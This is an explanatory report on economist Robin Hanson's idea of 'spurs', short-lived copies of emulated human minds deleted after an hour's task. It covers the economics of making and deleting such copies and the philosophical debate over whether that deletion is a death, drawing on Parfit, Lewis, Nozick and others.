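# Short-lived copies of emulated minds and what their deletion means

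## What is an emulated mind, and what is a short-lived copy?

An emulated mind is what would result if engineers scanned a particular human brain in fine detail and ran a working model of it on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would remember that person's childhood, share that person's opinions and approach a task in that person's way. Nobody has built one. Economists and philosophers have written about the prospect largely because anyone with the file and some spare hardware could copy such a mind exactly, including its memories, which was not possible with any earlier mind.

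Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out in the most detail what might follow from brain emulation. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes an economy in which most brain emulations, or "ems", are temporary copies that finish one short task and then end. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur". Whether a spur's end is a death, and whether the spur would have reason to fear it, depends partly on what the technology could do.

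### Making an emulation

Hanson described this procedure earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Researchers would need a rule for each type of small brain part, which might be a synapse, a single cell or a cluster of cells. The rule would give the part's next state and outgoing signals, based on its current state and incoming signals. Researchers would then take one brain apart and record every part, its state and its connections. A computer would repeatedly apply the rules to all the parts together, while a robot or virtual body supplied sights and sounds and carried out movements. Hanson requires only that the rules be accurate enough for the whole to behave, in general, as the original brain did. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain.

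Emulating a brain doesn't require anyone to understand how it thinks. Speaking with Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared the process to moving an old program to a new computer. Engineers can either rewrite the program, which requires understanding it, or write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one. With an emulator, the program runs as before, even if no one understands how it works.

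Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and call a model that merely matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Building an emulation in this strict sense takes more than a map of the brain's wiring, which shows which cells connect but leaves open much about how strongly they act on each other and how learning changes them. Researchers normally fill that gap by recording living cells at work, but Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of the human brain at the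 level of single cells will never be possible. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how cells behave from their structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

No human emulation exists, and the closest attempts involve worms, flies and small fish. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Programs have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but their wiring comes from coarse brain scans and statistical estimates, and the one that the report describes ran at least 65 times slower than real time. The startup Eon Systems claims to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full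 brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon announced this in March 2026, according to a Russian article, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), which explains that the underlying model took only the connections and the number of contacts from the fly's brain map and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reviewed a later wave of fly-brain demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, expects a human brain emulation within the next few decades. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives much the same forecast,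 but an Allen Institute scientist also co-wrote the report, so the two forecasts are hardly independent.

### Storage, copying and speed

Once a brain is a running program, its condition at any instant is a long list of numbers. Hanson assumed in 1994, for illustration, that running a brain model takes 10^15 bits of memory, which is about 125 terabytes. A stored list is a snapshot. An operator can load a snapshot to return an em to its earlier condition after an accident, or load it into a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds are then identical at the moment of loading and begin to differ as soon as they see and hear different things. Hanson thinks ems could afford a new snapshot every five subjective minutes (five minutes as the em experiences them).

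An em can experience more or less time than passes on the clock. The brain works in parallel, so a computer with more processors can run the same steps faster. Hanson told Fitch that doubling an em's speed should double the cost, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. Outside that range, the cost rises more steeply.

Because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a short-lived copy made for a given job costs the same to run at any speed. Let c be the cost of running an em for one clock hour at human speed, and let s be its speed as a multiple of human speed. One clock hour then costs c × s. A job that takes T subjective hours occupies the hardware for T/s clock hours, so the whole job costs c × s × T/s, or c × T. A faster em finishes the job sooner for the same total cost. Running an em slowly does reduce its cost per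 calendar year. At a thousandth of human speed, it costs a thousandth as much per year, but it lives through less than nine subjective hours in that time.

### Ana and her copy

Suppose that Ana is an emulated lawyer whose office runs at human speed. She makes a copy of herself, which spends an hour reviewing a contract and then reports its findings. Ana's system then deletes the copy. Ana, who was working on something else during that hour, reads the report but never gains the copy's memory of reviewing the contract. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical, the whole episode would take 3.6 seconds of clock time.

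Ana is the original, meaning the em who was copied and who carries on afterwards. "Original" does not refer to the biological woman whose brain was scanned, or imply that Ana has a better claim to be Ana than the copy has. Just after 9:00, both remember eating the same breakfast and deciding to make a copy. The event at 9:00 is a branching, which philosophers also call fission. In a branching, one mind gains two or more successors who share its past and then diverge. All the copies that descend from one scanned human form a clan, so Ana's clan includes Ana, her spurs and any copies of her with separate careers.

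Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires by its close. He expects many spur tasks to take about a subjective hour, and argues that this saves money. His 1994 article also describes a lawyer, who is considering an offer to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to start from scratch, without her painting, her spouse or her job, and she asks whether it would find its life worth living. That copy would have a career ahead of it, whereas Ana's has an hour, plus whatever the arrangements for 10:00 allow.

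### What can happen at 10:00

In the example, the system deletes the copy by clearing the hardware and keeping no snapshot. The report survives, and Ana still has everything she and the copy had in common up to 9:00, but the copy's experience of the last hour is lost. Even if somebody kept a snapshot from 9:00, a new copy made from it would know nothing about the contract. "Ending" a running copy here means stopping it for good in this way, and the term leaves open whether anybody has died.

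Ana could instead have the system save a snapshot of the copy at 10:00 and then stop running it. The only cost after that would be storage. If someone restarted the copy ten years later, it would notice no gap, although no one might ever have a reason to pay for restarting it.

Retirement keeps the copy running after its work, usually at a much slower speed. Hanson calls slow retirement very cheap and likens the retirees to ghosts. Like spurs, some of them do not appear in an em's default view of a virtual space. The value of retirement to the copy depends on how long it lasts by the calendar, and the copy could experience anything from less than a day to centuries of leisure. Hanson concedes that instability in em civilisation limits a slow retiree's expected lifespan, and he guesses that the whole em era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. At a thousandth of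 human speed, two calendar years amount to about 18 subjective hours. Whatever came next might keep the retirees running, but they would have little say in it.

The remaining possibility is to merge the copy's memories back into Ana, so that at 10:01 she remembers both her own hour and the hour with the contract. The copy's experience would then continue as part of hers, which would change the case a great deal. Hanson assumes that ems cannot do this, and the comparison with moving old software explains why. A machine can copy a mind by reproducing every number, without anyone understanding it, but merging two minds requires someone to know what the numbers mean. The copy's memory of the contract would presumably consist of small changes across a great many connections, and Ana's own connections would have changed in other ways during the same hour. In Orion's Arm, the encyclopedia of a fictional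 universe, the parts of diverging copies no longer correspond one to one, and averaging the two copies does not produce a viable person.

The assumption is more about when minds could merge than whether they could. Hanson wrote in 1994 that people may achieve merging once they understand the brain's larger organisation, but that the era of uploads, his earlier word for ems, would be over by then. In the book, too, ems can be altered only through a limited set of tweaks. Hanson does consider a weaker alternative feasible without a deep understanding of the brain. Two ems could put matching brain areas into matching states and so read the surface of each other's minds. Ana might get a richer report this way than a written one, but it would still fall short of merging.

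It is harder to judge how safe the assumption is for Ana. A copy that has diverged for only an hour is the easiest kind to merge, so a technique far too crude for copies who had lived apart for years might work for her. If so, merging could become possible for spurs before it did for anyone else.

### Whether the copies are conscious

If Ana's copy felt nothing, deleting it would not harm it. People debating spurs mostly assume that the copies are conscious, that there is something it is like to be the one who reads the contract. The rest of this report is based on the same assumption, which is a large one. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that some people would doubt that a brain model feels anything. He replied that the model must act as if it feels, because it must act like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe that it does. That prediction may be sound, but it is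 not evidence that those people will be right. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, complained on Econlib in 2016 that throughout the analysis Hanson tacitly treats ems as being as human as anyone alive. Caplan thought that if Hanson were really agnostic, about half the book would concern the biological humans of the period, who get roughly 2% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their technical survey.

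Philosophers disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind before any of these works appeared. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on a pattern of causes and effects, whatever material carries it, so a strict emulation of a conscious brain would also be conscious. John Searle argued against this in 1980 that a computer model of understanding understands nothing, just as a model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Questions about death, fear and welfare depend on who is right, but Hanson's economic analysis does not, because an employer pays for the contract review and not for what the reviewer feels.

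### Earlier versions of the case

Hanson's 1994 article, published in the small futurist magazine *Extropy*, gives the short-lived copy only a minor part, as a gamble that fails. Someone makes a copy in the hope of a big payoff, but the copy runs out of money and has to leave its hardware. Hanson remarks that some people would think this little worse than forgetting a party. By 2016, he was describing short-lived copies as the ordinary way to get work done.

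Novelists were writing about copied minds at about the same time or earlier. Hanson pointed his readers to Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man* (1991) for a fictional account of taking a brain apart and modelling it. Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) opens with a copy who wakes in a virtual room and finds that his original has disabled the command that would let him shut himself down. David Brin's *Kiln People* (2002) is closer to Ana's case. Its characters send out clay duplicates of themselves to run errands, and each duplicate lasts about a day. If it gets home in time, its owner can load its memories, so it has a reason to return that Ana's copy lacks.

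## Why would a worker make a copy only to delete it?

Ana could have read the contract herself or made a lasting copy to share the work. Hanson expects employers to prefer a spur because it costs less. Somebody has to pay for a lasting worker's hardware even while she sleeps or takes days off, but a spur can end before it needs either. The saving would hardly matter to a firm that paid its lawyers human salaries, but copying would probably push wages down until running costs were a large part of what an employer paid.

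### Why wages would fall

A lawyer in Hanson's 1994 article shows how this could happen in one trade. She has to decide whether to let someone pay for a copy of her. While lawyers earn far more than their hardware costs, she thinks the copy could repay a loan for its own computer and still find its life worth living, so she agrees. She keeps agreeing to further copies for the same reason, until pay for contract lawyers drops to the lowest income she would accept on a copy's behalf. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large fraction of them are copies of her, while many of the previous lawyers have lost their work. A few lawyers who think this way are enough to produce this result, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep pay up.

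Copying also makes hardware more expensive. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) describes how people make more copies as long as a rented computer costs less than an em can earn on it. The extra workers drive wages down, and their demand for computers drives rents up, until an em earns just enough to cover its running costs. Hanson makes a slightly weaker claim. He expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available.

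### Where the saving comes from

Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. He also expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. The following calculation is only an illustration of where such a factor could come from. Suppose that a lasting worker works 12 hours in every 24 and rests one day in seven. For each hour of work, her hardware runs for

24/12 × 7/6 = 2.33 hours.

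The lasting worker works 72 of the 168 hours in a week, so she runs for 2.33 hours per hour of work. A spur that starts rested and ends before it tires runs for one. If running an em costs c per subjective hour, an hour's work costs 2.33c from the lasting worker and c from the spur, a saving of 1.33c.

A spur can only start rested if somebody has slept, and that sleep costs money too, so the saving comes from sharing it among several spurs. If n spurs start from the same rested snapshot, each bears 1/n of the cost of that rest, and an hour's work costs c × (1 + 1.33/n). That is 2.33c for one spur, which saves nothing, 1.13c each for ten, and barely more than c each for a thousand. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a long blog post about *The Age of Em*, describes an extreme case. A "trunk" em spends every day on holiday, and each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them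 for 24 hours and deletes them. At any moment 99.9% of the ems are at work, though every copy remembers a life of constant holidays.

Fatigue within the day helps explain why many spurs would last about an hour. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson reports that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and six minutes of rest restores it. Workers need to spend roughly a tenth of the workday on breaks, and an hour-long spur can end about when a lasting worker would take one. If these breaks come out of the lasting worker's 12 hours, the cost factor rises from 2.33 to 2.59.

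If c is one dollar, using spurs saves $1.33 per hour of work. When lawyers earn $100 an hour, that is a little over 1% of the wage, and an employer might not bother. But if competition has driven the price of an hour's legal work down to $2.50, a firm with lasting workers makes 17 cents an hour. A rival that uses spurs can charge $2 and make almost a dollar, while the first firm would lose money at that price. Shulman expects even a modest advantage of this kind to let ems who accept deletion outbid the others for hardware.

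### What the employer loses

Hanson acknowledges that what a spur learns from its task is lost when the spur ends. On the figures above, a lasting worker is the better choice only if what she learns from an hour's work is worth more than 1.33 times the cost of running her for that hour. For Hanson's range of two to three, the threshold is between one and two times that cost.

A small lesson can pass this test if it gets enough use. Suppose an hour's work teaches Ana something that saves a minute of running time in every later hour of work. The lesson repays the extra 1.33c after 80 later hours. Working alone, Ana would take a little over a week to work that long. If her clan made its next 80 one-hour spurs from Ana after she had learned the lesson, they could repay the cost within a single hour by working at the same time. The cheapest arrangement is therefore probably a mixture of a few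 lasting ems who learn and many spurs who use what they learned. Hanson makes a similar point about training, which becomes cheaper when an employer trains one em and then copies it. He adds that employers would want trainees to vary widely in productivity but workers to vary little, presumably because they could copy the best trainee and ignore the rest.

Deleting Ana's spur also loses only part of what it learned, because the spur can put much of what it found into its report. If a thousand spurs review similar contracts, many will learn the same thing, and the clan couldn't combine their separate lessons in one mind without merging the copies. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that ems can no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. By leaving an hour of routine contract work to a spur, Ana avoids using up an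 hour of her career.

Spurs are poorly suited to work in which each hour depends on the ones before. Hanson thinks that very fast ems, alone or in small teams, might spend their whole subjective lives building a single software system. An em who had spent decades on such a system would be valuable for remembering why every part of it was there. A spur copied from that em would remember this too, but its own discoveries would be lost when it was deleted unless it wrote them down.

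Handing over the results can also wipe out the saving. Suppose that a spur takes 20 minutes to write up an hour's work, and that Ana takes 30 minutes to absorb the report. Ana's time costs 2.33 times as much to run as the spur's, so the handover costs as much as 90 minutes of the spur's time. Using the spur saved the equivalent of only 80 minutes, so it would have been cheaper for Ana to do the job herself. Surgery needs much less handover. Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical surgeon who performs five operations a day and needs to remember nothing from one day to the next. The hospital lets the surgeon sleep once and then takes a snapshot. When a copy gets tired, it finishes its operation, and the hospital deletes it and starts a fresh copy from the snapshot for the next patient.

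### Starting every task at the best moment

Shulman's case for short-lived copies starts with how much people's output varies with fatigue, recent distractions and boredom with repetitive tasks. An employer could save an em's state at regular intervals and find out which snapshot produces the best work. Whenever a short task came up, the employer would start a copy from that snapshot, delete it when the task was finished, and give the hardware to another fresh copy.

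Some jobs take longer to prepare for than the em's best state would last. For these, Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot after the em has learned what the job requires. Ana might read a long file on a merger, sleep, and save her state the next morning. Twenty copies could then start from that snapshot with the file fresh in mind, and each could check one part of the agreement. Shulman thinks the procedure might multiply productivity "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour.

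Multiplying Shulman's gain by Hanson's factor of two or three would be a mistake, because Shulman's gain includes the hours that people lose to sleep and Hanson's presumably does too. Shulman also counts better work in each hour, while the earlier calculation counted only the number of hours. His "severalfold" is a guess about how much the best snapshot would raise output, since he offers no measurement for ems and his evidence comes from studies of tired and bored humans.

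Shulman considers another use of deletion more important. Starting from the best snapshot multiplies output once, but better training could raise it repeatedly. An employer could put thousands or millions of copies of one em through different courses, test them all, make the next generation from the best performer, and delete the rest to free the hardware. The same method would work for software changes that imitate drugs or surgery, though Shulman expects most of those changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

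### Work that depends on forgetting

Employers may accept the loss of a copy's memories because short-lived copies cost less to run, but in some jobs customers pay for that loss. Hanson suggests that spurs could protect privacy in counselling, auditing and law enforcement. A client could tell a counsellor's spur something shameful and get its advice without the original counsellor ever learning the secret. An auditor's spur could read all of a firm's accounts and report only whether they were in order. A police spur could search somebody's private files and report only the crimes it found.

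This protects the innocent suspect to some extent, because nobody who read the files still exists. It also removes a common objection to searches, so police might search far more people. Shulman suggests that if every guard started from the same tested snapshot and worked only briefly, a government could assign one to each resident without worrying that the guards' loyalties would drift. He points out that this could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. He also suggests that a country might admit foreign arms inspectors more readily if their operators regularly returned them to an earlier snapshot, because the inspectors couldn't carry home what they had seen and help plan an attack.

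Hanson also proposes a "safe". Suppose that Ana advises a client, Ben, to abandon a deal, but her reason is something that another client told her in confidence. She and Ben each send a spur into a sealed computer. Ana's spur tells Ben's spur everything, and Ben's spur decides whether the advice is right. The computer releases only a yes or a no, and both spurs end. If the answer is yes, Ben knows that a copy with his own judgement heard Ana's reason and agreed with her, but he doesn't learn what the reason was. Hanson thinks rulers might use safes in the same way to reassure wary citizens.

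For a safe to work, Ben must be sure that the machine really ran his copy and that Ana couldn't tamper with it. His spur hears only what Ana's spur chooses to tell it and can't leave to check, so a good liar might deceive it. Even one yes-or-no answer reveals something, and twenty are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so Ana would have to limit how often Ben could ask.

None of these jobs strictly requires deletion. Permanently isolating the copy would protect the secret equally well, at some cost and for as long as nobody broke in. The jobs do rule out merging, or any other way for the original to gain the copy's memories.

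### How well the assumptions hold up

If emulation works at all, cheap copying is the safest of the assumptions. On the earlier figures, an hour-long spur saves money as long as making it costs less than 80 minutes of running time. If ems can afford a snapshot every five minutes, as Hanson thinks, making a spur probably costs much less than that.

For wages to fall, clans must also compete with each other. A clan with a skill that no other clan had could limit the number of its copies and charge a high price. Hanson noted this in 1994 and compared it to software, which companies sell for far more than the cost of another copy to recover their development costs. Such a clan could still save money with spurs, but it could also afford to do without them.

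Governments might restrict copying, and the effect on spurs would depend on how they did it. A tax on running time would raise the cost of lasting workers and spurs in the same proportion, leaving the ratio between them at 2.33. A flat tax on each copy would weigh most on the shortest-lived copies. A tax equal to the cost of 80 minutes of running time would cancel the saving from an hour-long spur, but a 12-hour spur saves 16 hours of running time and would still be worth making. Hanson preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, and doubted that a ban would last because some country would probably allow what others forbade.

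Shulman agrees that restricting copying and deletion would be difficult. If an economy of ems doubled every few weeks, a country that permitted both without limit might soon overpower its neighbours unless they dropped their own restrictions. Only a global authority could enforce the rules. This argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. If an em economy took years to double, countries that restricted copying would have time to negotiate, or to punish those that didn't.

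Merging would make temporary copies more attractive to employers, because Ana could send out a copy for an hour and keep what it learned.

The last assumption, that no cheaper artificial intelligence arrives before ems, has lost the most plausibility since Hanson made it. He began his 1994 argument by supposing that AI is hard. Based on nine years of AI research, he expected computers to match the brain's power well before anyone could program them to match its intelligence. But he noted in a footnote that existing hardware might be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer, which is Ana's job. In the book, he still expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived.

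The reviewer at Slate Star Codex thought the evidence for this was weak. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They said 5% to 10% of the way to human level, and he concluded that the rest would take centuries. In formal surveys, AI researchers typically predicted human-level AI in less than fifty years, sooner than the century or so that Hanson allowed for ems. The reviewer added that engineers usually build a working device before they understand the biological version, as with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which didn't flap its wings.

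Events since then have supported the reviewer. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and Schons writes in Asimov Press that he originally studied emulation to make AI safer, but that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of that reason. AI work already sells for less than people charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is cheap partly because it still can't do many things that the best humans can. Once it can, Patel expects the price of computing to rise towards the value of the labour it replaces, perhaps to 15 times its current level, and to fall again only when robots can make the hardware cheaply. An em that arrived during that period would have to compete with AI systems for expensive hardware. If an AI system could review a contract for less than it cost to run Ana's spur for an hour, no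 firm would hire Ana or her spur to save money.

Hanson was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, but he has always made it conditional. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said his book describes what happens if ems are the first cheap AI of human ability. Ems now look unlikely to come first, though the obstacles to emulation could shrink and progress in AI could stall.

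Part of the economic argument holds even if other kinds of AI arrive before ems. In *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that human wages should fall to the subsistence level of AIs once AIs can replace most human labour, because people can increase the number of AIs, like the number of ems, very fast. Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib in 2016 that Hanson greatly overstated the difference between a world of ems and a world of AI in general, but Hanson's later argument makes the two worlds similar on wages. They still differ greatly on spurs, because the factor of two or three comes from a human brain's need for sleep and leisure, which a tireless program doesn't have.

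Cheaper AI would threaten the safe less than it would the other uses. Ben trusts the answer because it comes from a copy of himself. An AI lawyer, however cheap, couldn't give him the same reason for trust unless it could predict his judgement almost as well as he could.

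## Is the deletion of a short-lived copy a death?

Hanson compares losing a copy to being too drunk to remember a party. He first made the comparison in 1994, about the copy whose gamble fails. He accepted that many people would refuse the gamble because they dislike the prospect of "death" (his quotation marks), while others would reason that "they" lose only their experiences since the last copying. His book applies the same idea to spurs. According to Hanson's summary, ems see a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. In his public talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says the copy can think of itself as a creature with a short life, or as part of someone who won't remember this part.

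Deleting a short-lived copy is in many ways like forgetting an evening of drinking. If Ana forgets a party, or if her copy reads a contract and is deleted after an hour, nobody later remembers the experience, but Ana keeps her job, her friends and her plans. Both the drinker and the copy were awake during the time that was lost.

The drinker is left with a gap in her memory, but the copy has no later life in which there could be a gap. The drinker goes home, sleeps and wakes up. The woman at breakfast continues from the woman at the party, and she may have a bruise or a grudge that she can't explain. Nobody continues from the copy's state at 10:00, since Ana at 10:01 continues from the Ana who spent that hour on other work.

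Emulation makes possible a case between these two, the rollback. Suppose an operator saves Ana's state at 9:00, lets her work until 10:00, and then replaces her with the 9:00 snapshot. Shulman writes that some people might find replacing an em with a copy from the night before no worse than waking after a night out and remembering nothing. As with the spur, nobody continues from the 10:00 state. The only difference is that the 9:00 state spends the hour in storage instead of running on a second machine. If a rollback is only forgetting, the spur's end can be a death only because the 9:00 state was also running elsewhere during that hour. If a rollback is a death, Hanson's comparison fails even for a single em who has never made a spur.

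### Patients who respond and don't remember

Nobody can roll back a human brain, but anaesthetists regularly produce experiences that patients don't remember. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what researchers can learn about consciousness from anaesthesia, explains how to detect some of them. Before giving the drug that paralyses the patient, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. A patient who is awake can then squeeze that hand on request, even though the rest of their body is paralysed. Researchers use this isolated forearm technique because patients can't report afterwards an experience that left no explicit memory.

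In 2017, Robert Sanders and colleagues reported a trial of the technique with 260 adults at six hospitals. They asked each patient to squeeze shortly after an anaesthetist had inserted a breathing tube. Twelve patients (4.6%) did so, a figure the researchers considered conservative, and five of the twelve squeezed again to report pain. The researchers later questioned 253 of the patients, and none remembered anything from the operation.

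Patients rarely remember being awake during anaesthesia. In *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, a study of 61,436 patients, nineteen claimed to have been aware and a committee rejected three of the claims, leaving about one patient in 3,800. Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa (2024), in *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, questioned 300 patients in the recovery unit, after a week and after a month, in case memories surfaced late. They found awareness in 0.3%, which would be a single patient. The studies covered different patients and drugs, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but many more patients seem to respond than remember.

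Squeezing a hand is much simpler than reviewing a contract. Eric Neyman describes a fuller case in *My hour of memoryless lucidity*. After dental surgery under sedation, he talked to his girlfriend for an hour, completely lucid but with almost no short-term memory. A comment on the post lists the drugs as midazolam, propofol, fentanyl and ketamine. This is one man's account of an hour he could barely remember, but it suggests that someone can think and converse without remembering it afterwards. Doctors also rely on forgetting. Salis and Brenna (2022) point out in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* that conscious sedation can prevent a patient from remembering a procedure while only partly relieving the pain.

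Nobody thinks that these patients died during the operation, so an experience can disappear from memory without anyone's death. This supports Hanson on memory. But each patient's brain continued without a break from the squeeze to the recovery room and, according to the review, may have kept implicit memories. The sedated patient is therefore like the drinker. The case would match that of Ana's copy only if a surgeon destroyed the patient after the squeeze while a duplicate, made before the operation, carried on elsewhere, and few people would call that amnesia.

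### Descendants and siblings

In Derek Parfit's thought experiment, a teletransporter scans a traveller's body, destroys it, and builds an exact replica at the destination. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers survey whether the traveller survives. About 36% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. In 2020, the figures were about 35% and 40%, but the later survey reached a wider group, so the change doesn't show that individual philosophers changed their minds. The 2020 survey also included a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, for which about 27% favoured survival and 54% favoured death.

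Shulman cites the 2009 result as evidence that many people might accept a broad view of survival, but he sees that it doesn't cover spurs. The replica is the traveller's descendant, because the machine built it from the traveller's last state. Shulman calls copies that come from a common ancestor "copy-siblings". The Ana of 9:30 and the copy of 9:30 both descend from Ana at 8:59, so they are siblings, and neither descends from the other.

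Someone who would happily use the teletransporter can therefore say that Ana survives the copying at 9:00, perhaps twice over. The copy's position at 10:00 is different from the traveller's, because no machine builds anyone from the copy's last state. To say that the copy survives as Ana, one must also claim that a person can survive as someone who merely shares their past. Parfit ruled this out in his 1971 article *Personal Identity*, where he stipulated that a chain of psychological continuity must run in one direction through time. It can't go back from the copy to the breakfast in their shared past and then forward to Ana.

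The same gap appears in *Philosophy Kills*, a blog post in which Hanson defends uploading as a way to survive. He argues that a person would still feel like the same person if we stopped all signalling in their brain and restarted it, or if we moved the stored information to new parts. If we moved it to two sets of parts, each resulting person would feel as much like the original as the original feels like their self of the day before. These cases all concern descendants, so they give Ana reason to go ahead with the copying at 9:00 but don't show that the copy carries on after 10:00.

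### What the theories of identity imply for Ana

In the 2020 survey, about 44% of the philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 19% a biological one. Parfit developed the best-known psychological view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He counts direct connections between a mind at one time and a mind at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a belief. Two minds are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as almost anyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. By this measure, Ana and her copy are both psychologically continuous with the woman who ate breakfast.

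Parfit uses a story about surgery to show why defining identity by continuity causes trouble. Each half of a man's brain could support his whole mind, and a surgeon transplants the halves into two different bodies. If only one transplant worked, the man would presumably survive. If both work, he can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that he is neither, although it is hard to see why the success of the second transplant would stop him from surviving. Those who want to define identity by continuity therefore usually add the condition that the continuity must not branch.

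With that condition, the woman who ate breakfast ceases to exist at 9:00 and two new people take her place, one of whom dies at 10:00. But this would mean that copying Ana harmed her more than deleting the copy will, and that her survival depended on whether a second machine started properly. Parfit took such results to show that identity isn't what we should care about.

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), David Lewis tried to preserve identity by changing how we count people. He takes a person to be a series of momentary stages linked by memory and character. Two such series can share stages, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. On this view, there were two people at breakfast, and they shared every thought until 9:00. The one who dies at 10:00 is as old as Ana, rather than an hour old, and had the same childhood.

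If the clan later makes a thousand spurs from that morning's snapshot, Lewis has to say that 1,001 people ate one breakfast. He answers that we normally count people who share a present stage as one. Parfit raised a case close to the copy's, in which one of the two people dies soon after the division. Lewis replied in a 1983 postscript that before the division the two can only have a joint wish, perhaps that at least one of them survives, and that this wish comes true. This might satisfy both women at breakfast, but by 9:59 the copy has thoughts and wishes that Ana doesn't share.

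Under Robert Nozick's theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), at most one later person can be Ana. A later person is you if that person grew out of you, resembles you closely enough, and resembles you more closely than any rival does. If staying on the same hardware adds to the resemblance, the person who stays on Ana's hardware at 9:00 is the closest continuer, and the copy is a new person with Ana's memories. Otherwise the two tie, and neither is Ana. In both cases nobody continues the copy at 10:00. Its report changes a few of Ana's beliefs about the contract, but Nozick requires far more than that, so the copy dies. Many philosophers dislike how much a person's identity depends on rivals in this theory. If Ana's machine had failed at 9:00, the copy would have been Ana, even if its hour had gone exactly the same way.

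Other theories tie a person to a body. Eric Olson argues that each of us is a human animal. If so, the woman whose brain was scanned died in the scanner, and nothing that later happens in a computer could be her death. An em would be a different kind of thing, and whether it can die would be a separate question. Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that minds exist in patterns of activity, but that these patterns are far less portable than people suppose. In their lecture notes *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb use his view against Parfit. They ask why a theory that works for realistic events in life should also have to cover science fiction. That question is reasonable for humans, but copying would be a realistic event for ems.

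An em's nearest equivalent to a body is its hardware. If an em's identity depended on the machine that runs it, Ana's copy would be a separate being from the start and would die at 10:00. But Hanson expects ems to change speed by changing hardware, so on this view an em would also die every time it sped up.

A final possibility is that a person is a type with many instances, as a novel is a text with many printed copies. Mark Walker defended uploading along these lines in 2011. On this view, deleting one running copy of Ana wouldn't kill Ana, just as burning one printed copy of a novel doesn't destroy the novel. This theory best fits Hanson's position, because Ana survives whether the remaining instance is a descendant or a sibling of the deleted one.

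It is unclear how similar two instances must be to belong to the same type. If every detail counts, Ana and her copy belong to different types seconds after 9:00. If an hour's difference doesn't matter, it is hard to say why a year's should, and the whole clan begins to look like one person who almost never dies. A type also can't read a contract or have a headache, as the copy can. Robert Ettinger, a pioneer of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), raises a more basic objection in a message that appears in Biostasis' *Down with uploading*. He argues that calling two indistinguishable systems identical only expresses a preference about how to use words. The case for calling Ana and her copy identical is even weaker, because they are easy to tell apart by 10:00.

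### The man who got smaller

Bryan Caplan thinks that common sense settles the matter. On Econlib in 2009, he recalled asking Hanson whether he would still be alive if someone uploaded him and a gunman then blew off his biological head. Hanson answered, "I'd say that I just got smaller," and added that it all depended on what you choose to define as you. Caplan called this circular. He asked why, if he could define himself however he liked, he couldn't define himself as his Y chromosome, his writings or carbon. Hanson replied that there are limits to what people can choose to identify with.

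Caplan meant his story to show that uploading isn't survival, but it doesn't. Hanson and his upload could both be continuations of the earlier Hanson, even if they are now two people and one can be shot. The story is a much better objection to Hanson's account of spurs. In the story, as when a spur is deleted, two minds share a past, one of them stops, and nobody continues from its last moment. Most people would say that the man with the shotgun had killed somebody. Caplan complained in 2016, again on Econlib, that Hanson only pretends to set such questions aside. The complaint is fair for spurs, because calling a copy a part of the original answers one of those questions.

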